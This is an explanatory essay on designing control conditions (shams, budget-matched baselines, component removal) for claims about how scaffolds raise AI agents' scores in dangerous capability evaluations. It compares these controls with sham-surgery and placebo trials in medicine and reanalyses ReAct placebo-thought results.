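# Control conditions for scaffolding claims in dangerous capability evaluations

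## What a scaffolding claim says and what a control has to hold fixed

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. Evaluators usually run the model inside a scaffold, the program, prompts and tools that let it act, and the score can depend heavily on how much work they put into preparing it. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecast in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of the programming tasks in a benchmark with light preparation and 62.2% with thorough preparation. Developers and regulators tie stronger safeguards to certain levels of capability, called thresholds, so they need to know what caused a jump of that size. The cause may be the scaffold's design, extra computation, a well-chosen example in the prompt, a hint that leaked into the test, or ability the model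 had all along. A control condition is a second run of the test that changes a known factor and keeps most others the same, which helps an evaluator tell these explanations apart.

Suppose a company's web server has stopped serving pages, and somebody asks a language model to repair it. The model can only take in and produce text, so it cannot restart the server itself. A small program has to pass the error message to the model, run any command in its reply, feed the output back and repeat until the site loads or the budget runs out. That program is the core of the scaffold, which some authors call a "harness". The scaffold also includes the prompts, any memory and any step that picks between answers. A tool is a function the model can call through the scaffold, here a command line or a log reader. If the prompt contains a record of how an engineer diagnosed a full disk on another machine,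 that record is an exemplar.

A model and its scaffold together make an agent. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, defines an agent as a system that uses tools, runs in a loop and works out how to reach a goal. Elicitation means trying to get the best performance from a model after training, for example by rewording the prompt, allowing longer reasoning or adding a tool. A test that asks an agent to repair its own company's server becomes a dangerous capability evaluation, with the same parts, if the task is instead to break into a stranger's server.

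### Three claims in one sentence

If the model repairs more servers with an elaborate scaffold than without it, "the scaffold raised performance" is true, but readers can interpret that sentence as any of three different claims.

One kind of claim is about the package effect, the change in score when the whole scaffold is added, including the effect of any extra resources it uses. A company deciding whether to install the repair agent needs this figure, and can get it by running the same tasks with and without the scaffold. The scaffold may use twenty times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write, and that providers charge for). *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a review of how researchers test tools and reusable instructions for agents, counts this extra token use as part of the treatment and as one of the ways it works. A comparison with unequal token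 budgets therefore answers the company's question well, but it is poor evidence about the scaffold's design.

A component effect is the part of the package effect that one named ingredient accounts for. "Agents repair more servers when they write down competing diagnoses before acting" is a component claim. To test it, an evaluator needs two configurations that differ only in that ingredient. This is difficult because removing an ingredient usually also removes text, steps and tokens.

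Reachable capability is the best performance a given actor could get from the model with stated money, skill and time. This is often the figure that matters for safety, since an attacker has no reason to care which part of a scaffold produced the result. To measure it, the evaluator has to search through the scaffolds, prompts and budgets available to the actor and keep the best result, so no single pair of conditions is enough. A hobbyist and a state agency have different reachable capabilities with the same model, and NAAIMES notes that elicitation need not always aim at the upper bound, only at the level relevant to the question. The elicitation gap, which nobody observes directly, is the difference between a measured score and the score that better elicitation would reach.

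Huang (2026) points out in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* that a leaderboard row describes a whole configuration of model, scaffold, tools, prompts, stopping rule and budget. Crediting the model alone requires still more comparisons in the study design, such as several scaffolds per model and several models per scaffold.

### Writing the claim down

Zhang supplies a notation. Let x be a task (one broken server) and a a configuration of the agent. Agents behave randomly: the same one may repair a server on Monday and fail on an identical server on Tuesday. The quantity of interest is therefore expected success, μ_a(x), the share of runs in which configuration a would repair server x if the evaluator could repeat the attempt without end. The package effect of scaffold a against the comparison a′ is the average difference over tasks:

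τ(a, a′) = mean over x of [ μ_a(x) − μ_a′(x) ]

Suppose the scaffolded agent succeeds on three servers with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the bare model with probabilities 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The differences are 0.1, 0.3 and −0.1, so the package effect is their average, ten percentage points, even though the scaffold lowers the probability of success on the third server.

Finding out which tasks a scaffold makes an agent worse at takes many runs of each task. Zhang considers an agent that succeeds half the time on every task, with or without the scaffold, and is run three times per task in each configuration. By chance alone, the agent with the scaffold will record fewer successes than the agent without it on about 34% of tasks, and adding more tasks does not shrink that share. An evaluator who counted those tasks as harmed would wrongly report harm on about a third of the benchmark.

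Reachable capability, in the same notation, is a maximum rather than a difference. It is the highest mean of μ_a(x) among all configurations the actor could build and pay for. Each configuration that an evaluator has properly measured gives a lower bound on it.

The formula still leaves a good deal open, and drug researchers met the same difficulty earlier. ICH is the international body that harmonises rules for drug trials, and ICH's *E9(R1) Guideline*, adopted in 2019, sets out what researchers must specify before they design a trial. Zhang counts five attributes and carries them over to agents. For the server agent they come out roughly like this:

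- The treatment is the exact loop, prompts, tools and budget in each arm, including the arm described as "nothing".
- The population is the set of servers the claim covers. Faults that occur in practice are a different population from faults that a benchmark's builders found easy to stage.
- The variable is what the evaluator records for each run, for instance whether the site loads, or whether it still loads after a restart.
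- Intercurrent events are things that happen after the start and change what the outcome means. In a trial, a patient stops taking the drug. An agent may never call the tool, load a set of instructions and ignore them, hit a crash in the test equipment, or exhaust its tokens.
- The population-level summary is the figure that compares the arms, such as a difference in mean success.

Intercurrent events cause the most trouble, because ICH allows several ways of handling them and each yields a different number. When an agent runs out of tokens halfway through repairing a server, the evaluator can count that as a failure, score the server's state regardless of why the agent stopped, or estimate what would have happened with more tokens. In dangerous capability evaluations, the event that causes difficulty is a refusal. Counting refusals as failures fairly reflects what an ordinary user would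 get. An evaluator worried about an attacker who can get the model to comply needs a hypothetical estimate instead, and must specify the scenario it assumes.

Looking only at the runs in which the agent used the new tool can bias an estimate of the tool's effect. ICH warns trial designers against the equivalent, which is comparing subsets of patients selected by what happened to them after treatment began. Zhang gives a small example in which a tool does nothing and each run succeeds or fails on a coin toss. The agent happens to call the tool in exactly the runs that succeed. When those runs are compared with independent runs without the tool, the useless tool appears to raise success by 50 percentage points.

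### The kinds of control

The US Food and Drug Administration's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) is the standard account of control groups. According to it, control groups have one major purpose, which is to separate outcomes the treatment caused from outcomes with other causes. The types it covers are placebo, no treatment, a different dose, a treatment already known to work, and patients from outside the trial. Evaluators of scaffolds use an overlapping set of controls.

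| Control | In the server example | Rival explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| No scaffold | The model sees the fault report and logs once and writes one repair script | The model would have done as well without help |
| Sham condition | Same loop, steps and length, with unrelated matter where the key ingredient stood | Extra text, layout or steps did the work |
| Budget-matched baseline | A plain try-and-retry loop with about the same token allowance | More computation did the work |
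| Component removal | The full scaffold minus one part | The rest of the scaffold would have done as well alone |
| Negative control | A healthy server, where the right answer is "nothing is wrong" | The agent finds faults everywhere and the scoring rewards it |
| Positive control | The agent receives the true cause of the fault | The test could not have registered an improvement |

The sham condition is modeled on the placebo pill and on sham operations in surgery. According to FDA, a placebo design controls for every influence on the outcome other than the drug's own action, and patients' expectations are neither the only nor the major one. That purpose carries over to language models, even though they may not have expectations in any relevant sense. *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (2026), a study of a set of written instructions for programming agents, argues that a placebo of equal length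 should be a default control, because a gain that vanishes when compared with inert text of the same length never came from the content.

For a control that cannot help the agent, the inert text has to come from an unrelated activity. A page of general advice on calm troubleshooting might well help the server agent. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) used placebos made of general advice on the same activity as the instructions under test, and some of them changed the models' behaviour. Comparing the instructions with such a placebo tests whether the specific rules add anything to general advice.

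A budget-matched baseline needs a spending cap fixed in advance and a rule for dividing it within each arm because, in Zhang's analysis, the amount an agent spends is itself a result of the treatment. A scaffold that repairs easy servers quickly will spend little on them. If an evaluator cuts the baseline's budget to match after the fact, the scaffold's success determines how much the baseline can spend.

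Component removal looks like the most direct test of an ingredient, and researchers use it all the time. Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, show how it can go wrong. Their agent answers questions by querying databases. One of its tools, a translator, turned requests in business vocabulary into database queries, and the translator's output was also the only place where the agent could see the real names of tables and columns. Removing it took away an operation and a view at once. So the researchers added a third condition, a read-only lookup that returned the names and wrote no queries, and split the removal effect in two:

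full − removed = (full − lookup) + (lookup − removed)

With Gemini 3.1 Pro on one of the two database systems, removing the translator lowered the score by 6.6 points, which was not statistically significant. This small difference hid two larger effects, because translating lowered the score by 18.3 points while seeing the names raised it by 24.9. On the other system, where all table and column names were replaced with meaningless codes, removing the translator cut Gemini's success from 76.8% to 22.2%. That drop made the translator look indispensable, but the lookup outscored it in all eight settings tested, significantly in six. Removing the log reader in the server example would likewise take away both a way of searching and the agent's view of the logs.

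Positive controls check for what FDA calls assay sensitivity, the ability of a trial to distinguish a treatment that works from one that works less well or not at all. If an agent given the cause of every fault still repairs no more servers than before, the problem is probably in the test, such as a broken check or a time limit too short for any repair, and a finding of "no effect" for some other ingredient means little.

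Comparison with an outside group is the weakest type of control on the FDA's list, usable only in unusual circumstances because nobody can be sure the groups were alike. It is still common in agent research. Zhang notes that Agentless, a code-repair system, took its figures for rival agents from leaderboards and earlier reports and did not rerun them all in one set-up.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an evaluator has 200 broken servers. With no scaffold, the model reads the logs and writes one repair script. The full scaffold gives the model a loop, a command line and a notebook in which it must list competing diagnoses before each command. The sham scaffold is the same except that the model fills the notebook with an unrelated stock list of the same length. The budget-matched baseline has a plain loop, a command line and the same token cap as the full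 scaffold, but no notebook.

Success comes out at 30% with no scaffold, 45% with the full scaffold, 41% with the sham and 43% with the budget-matched baseline.

The package effect is 45 − 30 = 15 points. If the evaluator ran each server once per condition and treats the runs as independent, the 95% interval is about 6 to 24 points, so switching the scaffold on does help. A report that "diagnostic notebooks raise repairs by half" would be based on the same 15 points but would attribute the whole package's effect to one component.

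The notebook's content adds an estimated 45 − 41 = 4 points, with an interval from about −6 to 14. The evaluator cannot distinguish this from zero, and would need roughly 1,200 runs in each condition before the interval around a gap of that size excluded zero. Even then, the estimate would hold only against this sham. If copying out a stock list distracts the model, the estimate overstates the benefit of the notebook's content; if pausing to write helps, it understates the benefit of the notebook as a whole. The budget-matched comparison gives 45 − 43 = 2 points, also indistinguishable from zero. This is some reason to doubt that the notebook's design helps more than the extra budget alone, though it does not prove the two are equal.

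Reachable capability is at least about 45%, within sampling error, for an actor who has this scaffold and can pay for it. If the task were a break-in, the 43% would matter as much, because someone who had never heard of diagnostic notebooks could get nearly as far by running a simple loop. The notebook's weak result undercuts a claim about scaffold design but doesn't lower the estimate of danger. The four scores also don't set an upper limit on reachable capability, because nobody tried the notebook with ten times the tokens.

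The floor depends on how the evaluator arrived at the scaffold. If twenty scaffolds all had a true success rate of 40% and each was tried once on the same 50 servers, the best would score about 53% on average by luck alone. This is why NAAIMES recommends that evaluators tune on one part of the data and report results from another, with 70–80% of items for tuning and 20–30% held back as a rule of thumb. It lists failing to do so among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

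### Why the differences do not add up

The fifteen points can't be divided up by adding the differences between conditions. The sham beat the bare model by 11 points, the plain loop beat it by 13, and the notebook's content added 4 to the sham, for a total of 28. The sham agent and the plain loop both have a command line and a larger token allowance, so the total counts the gain from these twice.

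Better bookkeeping would not settle it, because ingredients can change each other's effects. The shares add up only if the notebook is worth as much on a small budget as on a large one, that is, if

μ(notebook and budget) − μ(budget) = μ(notebook) − μ(neither).

The invented evaluation has no condition with the notebook on a small budget, so it cannot check this. Placebo-controlled drug trials rest on a similar assumption, that the drug's effect equals the response to the drug minus the response to the placebo. Lund, Vase and colleagues (2014) tested that assumption on 48 healthy volunteers in *Randomised Controlled Trials May Underestimate Drug Effects*. They injected the volunteers with a painful salt solution, with or without a local anaesthetic, and varied what they told them about the injection. They hypothesised that the total effect would be smaller than the sum of the drug and placebo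 effects, in which case subtracting the placebo response makes a drug look weaker than it is.

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested scaffolds directly by running all 32 combinations of five common components. On questions that require facts from several documents, a small model scored 0.233 out of 1 with tool use alone and 0.177 with all five components. Adding a self-criticism prompt to tool use lowered the small model's score by 0.072 and raised a larger model's by the same amount, though that reversal comes from single runs. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the combinations scored about the same.

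Yet a formula that gives each component a fixed value, whatever else is switched on, accounted for about 92% of the variation among the small model's 32 combinations. Much of that fit probably comes from the tool, since combinations with it averaged 0.204 and those without it averaged 0.043. The formula was good enough to identify the tool as the most important component, but it could get the sign wrong for a component worth about as much as the notebook.

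## Sham operations in medicine and how far the comparison carries over

A sham operation leaves out the step that is supposed to treat the patient. The surgeon cuts the skin and may insert the usual instruments, but does not, for example, tie off an artery or place a stent. If patients do as well after the sham as after the real operation, the omitted step probably did not cause the improvement seen after the real one. The same reasoning applies to the agent with the sham notebook in the server example.

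### Operations that did no better than their shams

In the 1950s surgeons treated angina, chest pain caused by too little blood reaching the heart muscle, by tying off two arteries in the chest wall. They hoped this would send more blood to the heart. *An Evaluation of Internal-Mammary-Artery Ligation by a Double-Blind Technic* (Cobb, Thomas and colleagues, 1959) compared this operation with a sham, a skin incision under local anaesthetic. *Placebo in Surgical Research* (Hostiuc, Rentea and colleagues, 2016) reports that eight patients had the real operation and nine the sham, and that five in each group said they had improved significantly. Only two patients did better on exercise tests afterwards, and both had had the sham.

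Seventeen patients are too few to rule out a moderate benefit, but *Comparison of Internal Mammary Artery Ligation and Sham Operation for Angina Pectoris* (Dimond, Kittle and Crockett, 1960) reported much the same result in another eighteen. All five sham patients reported sustained relief, as did ten of the thirteen whose arteries the surgeon had tied. One sham patient went from fifteen nitroglycerin tablets a day to about one a week and believed he was cured. But the patients' heart traces after exercise had not changed, and thirteen of the fifteen patients with sustained relief still had abnormal traces. Another sham patient told his doctors that he felt much better and died the next day after moderate exertion. An evaluator who relied only on the patients' reports would have badly misjudged both procedures.

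Surgeons were performing more than 650,000 arthroscopic operations a year for osteoarthritis of the knee, at about $5,000 each. *A Controlled Trial of Arthroscopic Surgery for Osteoarthritis of the Knee* (Moseley, O'Malley and colleagues, 2002) assigned 61 patients to have the joint rinsed, 59 to have it rinsed and trimmed of damaged tissue, and 60 to a sham operation. For the sham, the surgeon made three one-centimetre cuts, asked for all the instruments, moved the knee about and splashed salt water to imitate the sound of rinsing. The patient stayed in the operating room as long as a real operation would have taken. Two weeks later, 13.8% of the sham group guessed that they had had the sham, as did 13.2% of the other patients, so the sham was convincing. After two years, mean pain on a scale from 0 to 100 was 51.6 in the sham group, 53.7 after rinsing alone and 51.4 after rinsing and trimming.

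A difference can miss statistical significance because a trial is small. Moseley and colleagues therefore estimated the smallest change that patients would notice, 13.5 points on that pain scale, and checked whether their 95% intervals excluded it. Across six scales and seven follow-up visits, the intervals excluded a noticeable difference in 72 of 84 comparisons. This is much stronger evidence than a finding of "no significant difference", and evaluators of scaffolds can run the same check. In the server example, the interval for the notebook's content ran from about −6 to 14 points, so if a gain of 10 points would matter, that evaluator cannot say the content is useless.

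In renal denervation, a treatment for high blood pressure, a doctor threads a catheter into the kidney arteries and destroys the surrounding nerves with radio-frequency energy. Two early trials without a sham procedure reported falls in blood pressure of 22 and 28 mm Hg. Doctors in more than 80 countries were using the treatment when *A Controlled Trial of Renal Denervation for Resistant Hypertension* (Bhatt, Kandzari and colleagues, 2014) tested it on 535 patients. Blood pressure fell by 14.1 mm Hg in the treated group and by 11.7 mm Hg in the sham group, whose arteries were only imaged. The difference of 2.4 mm Hg was not statistically significant.

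Bhatt and colleagues point to several possible causes of the sham group's large improvement besides belief in the treatment. Patients in a trial get close attention and may take their pills more faithfully. Regression to the mean is another possible cause. A trial that admits people because of a high blood pressure reading will include some whose reading was unusually high for them, and their next reading will tend to be lower with or without treatment.

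The trial could not confirm that the procedure had destroyed the nerves, because no test for this was easy to use in a large trial. The result could therefore mean that destroying these nerves does little for such patients, or that this catheter failed to destroy them. Evaluators of agents are better placed, since they can check a log to see whether the agent called the new tool.

### ORBITA and ORBITA-2

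Cardiologists often treat angina by widening a narrowed heart artery, usually with a stent, a small mesh tube that holds it open. In the trial reported in *Percutaneous coronary intervention in stable angina (ORBITA)* (Al-Lamee, Thompson and colleagues, 2017), researchers spent six weeks getting each patient's medication right, then gave 105 patients the procedure and 95 a sham. Six weeks later, the treated group's exercise time had risen by 16.6 seconds more than the sham group's (95% confidence interval −8.9 to 42.0).

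Stents may have seemed no better than a placebo in ORBITA because the patients' angina drugs had left little to relieve. Rajkumar, Foley and colleagues (2023) investigated this possibility in *A Placebo-controlled Trial of Percutaneous Coronary Intervention for Stable Angina*, known as ORBITA-2. They took patients off their angina drugs and kept those who then had at least one attack in two weeks and whose tests showed a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. These 301 patients were deeply sedated and wore headphones playing music during the procedure. After twelve weeks, the mean symptom score was 2.9 with the procedure and 5.6 with the sham (lower is better). About 40% of the treated group and 15% of the sham group were free of angina, and the treated group could exercise for 59.5 seconds longer.

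Both trials can be right, because they estimated different quantities. In the notation used earlier, they were

ORBITA: μ(stent and drugs) − μ(drugs)

ORBITA-2: μ(stent) − μ(neither)

The two effects are equal only if a stent helps a well-medicated patient as much as an unmedicated one. ORBITA-2 only approximates the unmedicated case, since its patients could restart drugs if they needed them. The size of the difference between the two trials is uncertain, because their intervals for exercise time overlap between 16 and 42 seconds, and ORBITA-2 also had longer follow-up, a different main outcome and some patients with several narrowed arteries. Together, the trials do show that a null result for stents on top of full medication did not prove that stents never work. The gains measured against a sham were still smaller than the 96 seconds that an unblinded trial had reported three decades earlier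 for a cruder version of the procedure.

Scaffold evaluators can easily repeat the mistake of overreading ORBITA. A prompt telling the agent to plan before acting might add nothing when the model already plans unprompted and the scaffold includes a review step, but the same prompt might help a smaller model in a bare loop a good deal. If the threat is an attacker with the smaller model, the evaluator has to run the comparison in that setup.

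### Characteristic and incidental features

To design a sham, a researcher has to decide which part of the treatment to leave out. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum described that decision in the 1980s, and *The relativity of 'placebos'* (Howick, 2016) defends a modified version of his account. Grünbaum calls a treatment's features characteristic if they produce its benefit according to a theory of how the treatment works, and incidental otherwise. With the antidepressant Prozac, the compound fluoxetine is characteristic, while the pill casing, the glass of water and the conversation with the doctor are incidental. A treatment is a placebo for a disorder if none of its characteristic features helps that disorder. The same treatment can therefore be a placebo for one disorder but not another; sugar, for example, is not a placebo for someone with dangerously low blood sugar.

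Whether a control counts as a sham therefore depends on the theory under test. Howick imagines three acupuncturists. The first believes that needles relieve back pain only at the traditional points, so she considers needles placed elsewhere a proper sham. The second believes that piercing the skin anywhere helps, and would want a needle that only appears to pierce it. Researchers have built one, with a blunt tip that slides back into its shaft. The third believes that pressure on the skin is enough, so she considers the retracting needle a weaker form of the treatment.

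Likewise, the sham notebook fairly tests only the theory that the competing diagnoses help. If the theory is that any pause to write helps, the two arms should tie. A report on a sham comparison should therefore state the theory being tested along with the score.

Howick adds that a placebo control must reproduce all the effects of the incidental features and no others. If the control lacks one of these effects, researchers will credit that effect to the treatment. They will miss a real benefit if the control contains something helpful. For example, researchers testing drugs against high cholesterol once filled their placebo capsules with olive oil, before they had evidence that it lowers cholesterol.

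Howick's definition of a characteristic feature can be criticized as circular. The feature must be something other than the expectation that the treatment works, and it must bring a benefit beyond a legitimate placebo control. But researchers can't tell whether a control is legitimate unless they already know which features are characteristic. Howick accepts that they may have to reclassify features after a trial, just as they revise other theories. *Placebo Effects in Psychotherapy* criticizes the use of Grünbaum's concept in that field because it predates most experimental work on placebos, and argues that causes such as expectation and past learning should no longer be called "incidental". The label matters little for designing a control, as long as the researcher states which features both arms share.

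### Active placebos and dismantling trials

Patients can sometimes work out which arm of a trial they are in. Tricyclics, an older class of antidepressants, often cause a dry mouth, and a patient who has read the consent form may take this as a sign that she is on the real drug. This raises her hopes, which may improve her condition. An active placebo imitates such side effects without containing the drug's characteristic ingredient. Howick reports that antidepressants showed a smaller advantage over active placebos than over ordinary ones, which suggests that part of the apparent benefit came from patients and staff guessing correctly.

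For an agent, the side effects of a scaffold are longer transcripts, more model calls, slower runs and a fuller context (the text the model can take into account at one time). An empty notebook does not reproduce these, but a notebook in which the agent must write the same amount of unrelated text reproduces most of them. That makes it closer to an active placebo, which imitates a drug's side effects, than to a sugar pill.

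Psychotherapy is the medical treatment most like prompting, because it also consists largely of words. *Psychotherapy and Placebos* describes a proposal to count a therapy's specific techniques as characteristic and the factors common to all therapies as incidental. A dismantling trial tests the techniques more directly by comparing a full therapy with the same therapy minus one component. In a well-known 1996 trial, the psychologist Neil Jacobson and colleagues compared three treatments in about 150 depressed outpatients. One group received full cognitive therapy, another received only the part that encourages patients to become more active, and a third received that part plus work on negative thoughts, but not the work on deeper beliefs. The researchers found no evidence that the full therapy did better, either at the end of treatment or six months later.

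With about fifty patients per group, the 95% interval around such a difference extends roughly 0.4 standard deviations each way, so the studies could have missed a modest benefit. Dismantling a therapy also increases the dose of the remaining components if sessions keep their length, because therapists use the freed time for them. Similarly, an agent that no longer fills in a notebook can use the tokens for more repair attempts, in which case the evaluator is comparing the notebook with those extra attempts rather than with nothing. That comparison is useful for someone with a fixed budget.

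### What stands in for a patient's hopes

A sham control is useful even when the subject has no expectation of benefit. Howick gives the example of a placebo injection in unconscious patients, which still controls for the needle, the bulking agents and the enthusiasm of the staff. In agent tests, a sham scaffold can similarly control for the extra text, steps and attempts that a real scaffold adds.

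Regression to the mean carries over because it doesn't depend on psychology. Suppose the bare model repairs each of 100 servers half the time. On its first run it fails on about 50. The evaluator then tries a useless scaffold on those 50, and the agent repairs about 25 of them by luck. A report could truthfully state that the scaffolded agent repaired half of the servers the bare model had failed to repair. To avoid crediting the scaffold for that luck, the evaluator has to rerun the bare model on the same 50 servers, where it would also repair about 25.

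### Blinding the scorers and tuning both arms equally

In medicine, blinding means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. A scaffold test often requires blinding the people involved, though not the model. A grader scoring agents' plans for a break-in may give a plan more credit because it is long and orderly, or because she knows it came from the new scaffold. Evaluators can remove labels and telltale formatting, mix the transcripts, and afterwards ask graders to guess each one's source, as Moseley and colleagues asked patients to guess which treatment they had received.

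Patients may guess their treatment correctly because it worked, even if the blinding held. In ORBITA-2, patients guessed at about chance level when they left hospital and somewhat better than chance twelve weeks later, by which time many in the treated group no longer had angina. Graders may likewise recognise the better scaffold from its better results.

Blinding matters less when a program checks the outcome, such as whether a website loads. Such a check resembles the electrocardiograms in the study by Dimond and colleagues, which stayed abnormal while the patients reported relief. Someone still has to decide which runs to discard because the test equipment crashed, and should do so without knowing which arm each run came from.

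A surgeon cannot be blind to the operation he performs. Moseley and colleagues kept their surgeon out of the assessments and gave every patient the same walking aids, exercise programme and painkillers. The developer of a scaffold cannot be blind either, and he has more room to influence the result. He may spend two weeks rewording prompts and fixing bugs in his own scaffold, but only an afternoon on the baseline.

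Testing on fresh tasks does not remove this bias. Suppose two scaffolds are equally well designed, and the true success rates of different wordings of each have a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 5 points. A developer who tries twenty wordings of his own scaffold and picks the best will reach about 49% on average. If he tries only two wordings of the baseline, the better one will average about 43%. The gap of six or seven points will show up on new servers too, but it comes from the extra tuning. A fair comparison gives both arms the same number of revisions or hours of tuning, fixed in advance. Ideally, someone who wants the baseline to win should tune it.

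### Where the comparison breaks down

Some controls are easier to arrange for agents than for patients. Howick notes that the ideal control would be the same person at the same time without the treatment, which no doctor can arrange. An evaluator can come close by restoring a server to its broken state and giving the same model the same fault in every condition. Chance still varies the runs, and a provider may change the model between them, but there is no equivalent of one trial arm receiving healthier patients. Shams also do less harm. In ORBITA, four patients in the placebo group suffered complications from a measuring wire and needed the real procedure. A sham notebook does no comparable harm to an agent, so an evaluator can use several shams where a surgical trial usually has one.

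The two comparisons also differ in purpose. If an operation does no better than its sham, surgeons should spare patients the risk and expense of the step the sham omits, but an attacker can keep using the whole scaffold after a similar result. Howick makes the related point that unblinded trials of approved drugs may predict everyday results better than blinded ones, because doctors prescribe these drugs openly.

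The comparison fails most seriously with the filler. A language model computes each word from all the text in its context, so a page about gardening can alter what it writes about a broken server. The page may distract the model or crowd out useful log lines. Writing filler may also help the model by giving it more computation before it acts. No text is known to be inert for every model and task, as a sugar pill is for a sore knee. Psychotherapy researchers have had similar trouble. Howick reports that a much-cited review of placebo effects counted relaxation, leisure reading and conversations about pets and football as placebos, and that a critic objected to the mixture.

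Researchers have nevertheless built shams for agents, using meaningless "thoughts" in worked examples and irrelevant text of matched length. Because any one sham may help or harm the agent, an evaluator should run more than one, along with an arm that has no filler. Suppose an agent with the full scaffold repairs 45% of the servers, and there are enough attempts to trust small differences. With a sham notebook, the agent repairs 41% if the notebook contains a stock list, 44% if it contains random words, and 36% if it contains a passage on gardening. The real notebook's content appears to be worth 4, 1 or 9 points, depending on the sham. But a plain loop with the same token cap and no notebook repairs 43%, so the gardening passage seems to have made the agent worse, which probably accounts for most of the 9 points.

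## ReAct agents, placebo thoughts and the choice of examples

In 2024, researchers at Arizona State University ran a real experiment similar to the sham notebook. They took ReAct, a widely used method for building agents, and replaced the reasoning in its worked examples with an empty phrase. Three of the four models they tested did roughly as well or better with the phrase. The choice of worked examples affected performance far more, and ReAct's inventors had never varied the aspect of that choice that made the difference.

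### The think–act–observe loop

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) wanted language models to reason in words while they acted. One of their tests was AlfWorld, a text game set in a simulated household. The player types commands such as "go to cabinet 1" and reads what happens. The six types of task are putting an object somewhere, putting two objects somewhere, examining an object under a lamp, and cleaning, heating or cooling an object before putting it away. A house can have more than 50 locations, and the player has to go to a cabinet to learn what it holds.

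Suppose the task is to put a spray bottle on the toilet. The program sends the model a description of the room and the task. The model may reply with a thought, for example that it must first find a spray bottle and that cabinets are a likely place to look. The program answers "OK" and nothing in the house changes, but the thought stays in the context, where the model reads it before choosing its next step. If that step is a command, the program runs it in the game and sends back the result, as in the server agent's loop.

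An ordinary agent chooses from a set of commands A on the basis of its context c_t, the record of everything it has seen and done so far. ReAct enlarges the set of choices to A ∪ L, where L is all possible text. When the model picks a thought â from L, no observation comes back, and the context simply grows:

c_{t+1} = (c_t, â)

So a thought can help only by changing what the model writes afterwards. This makes it a good candidate for a sham, because an evaluator can keep the step and the "OK" and change only the thought's wording.

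Yao and colleagues prompted PaLM-540B, a large Google model, without training it for this game. To show the format, each prompt opened with two complete games from the training set that a person had solved, with that person's thoughts written between the commands. Both examples were always of the same type as the game the model was about to play, so the prompt for a "heat" task opened with two solved "heat" tasks.

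### What the original comparisons removed

As their main control, Yao and colleagues deleted the thoughts from the examples and called the result Act. They had written out three games for each task type, and each prompt used an ordered pair of them, which gave six prompts. On 134 new games, ReAct succeeded 57% of the time on average and 71% with its best prompt, while Act reached 45% with its best. ReAct beat Act in all six paired trials. An older system, trained on 100,000 expert games for each task type, succeeded 37% of the time.

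Another comparison was closer to a sham control. The exemplars kept their thoughts, but these only broke down the goal and named the current subgoal, without saying where an object was likely to be or when a subgoal was complete. This version averaged 48%, with a best of 53%. The gap between 53% and 71% is some evidence that the content of the thoughts matters. However, the restricted thoughts were also more frequent, so the comparison changed both content and frequency.

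The gain was smaller on other tasks. On a simulated shopping site, thoughts raised success from 30.1% to 40.0%. On questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, thoughts raised accuracy only from 25.7% to 27.4%. The same model scored 29.4% on those questions when it reasoned step by step without looking anything up.

The 2022 ReAct study had no condition that kept the extra text and model calls but replaced the thoughts with text that had no meaningful content. It also had no condition that changed the type of examples in the prompt. Yao and colleagues described ReAct as robust to the choice of prompt, but all six of their prompts used example games of the same type as the test game.

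### Thirteen sets of exemplars

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, retested ReAct on AlfWorld with four newer models. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Instruct played all 134 games. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus played 60, ten of each type, because they cost more to run. The researchers changed only the exemplars and kept the new task and the game the same. They varied the position of the thoughts, the content of the thoughts, and how closely the exemplar resembled the task. The table gives success rates in per cent.

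| Exemplars | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| *Position:* all thoughts at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50 |
| The same, without names of objects and places | 41 | 50.7 | 33.3 | 46.6 |
| *Content:* placebo thoughts | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Steps within the thoughts in reverse order | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30 | 50 |
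| Two failed commands, no thoughts | 43.3 | 47 | 50 | 53.3 |
| Two failed commands, with thoughts explaining them | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 30 |
| *Similarity:* synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50 |
| Different goal location, pointless repeated moves | 30 | 42.5 | 23.3 | 46.6 |
| Shortest possible solution | 20.1 | 39.5 | 50 | 43.3 |
| One exemplar of another task type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60 |
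| Both exemplars of another task type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |
| One exemplar of every type | 32 | too long | 23.3 | 50 |

Moving all the thoughts to the start of the exemplar raised the three GPT models' scores by 17 to 20 points, which is more than chance would explain. Opus lost 6.6 points, or four games out of 60, which could easily be chance. This is fairly clear evidence that alternating thoughts with actions was not what made these models succeed at AlfWorld.

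### Placebo thoughts

In the placebo condition, every thought in the exemplars read "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." Verma and colleagues expected scores to fall sharply if ReAct's performance depended on the reasoning in the thoughts. They concluded that the content of the thoughts is not the source of ReAct's performance.

Their table supports this less firmly than they suggest. They ran the models at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's answers, and reported no error bars. But the choice of games is still a source of chance. If the games count as independent draws, the rough 95% intervals for the placebo's score minus ReAct's are:

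- GPT-3.5 Turbo: +2 points (−9 to 13)
- GPT-3.5 Instruct: −4 points (−16 to 8)
- GPT-4: +13 points (−3 to 30)
- Claude 3 Opus: −27 points (−44 to −10)

Opus, the model that did best with ReAct, is the only one whose interval excludes zero. It won 34 of 60 games with real thoughts and 18 with the placebo. Verma and colleagues mention this decline but don't account for it in their general conclusion. For the two GPT-3.5 models, the intervals are compatible with real thoughts scoring 9 or 16 points higher than the placebo.

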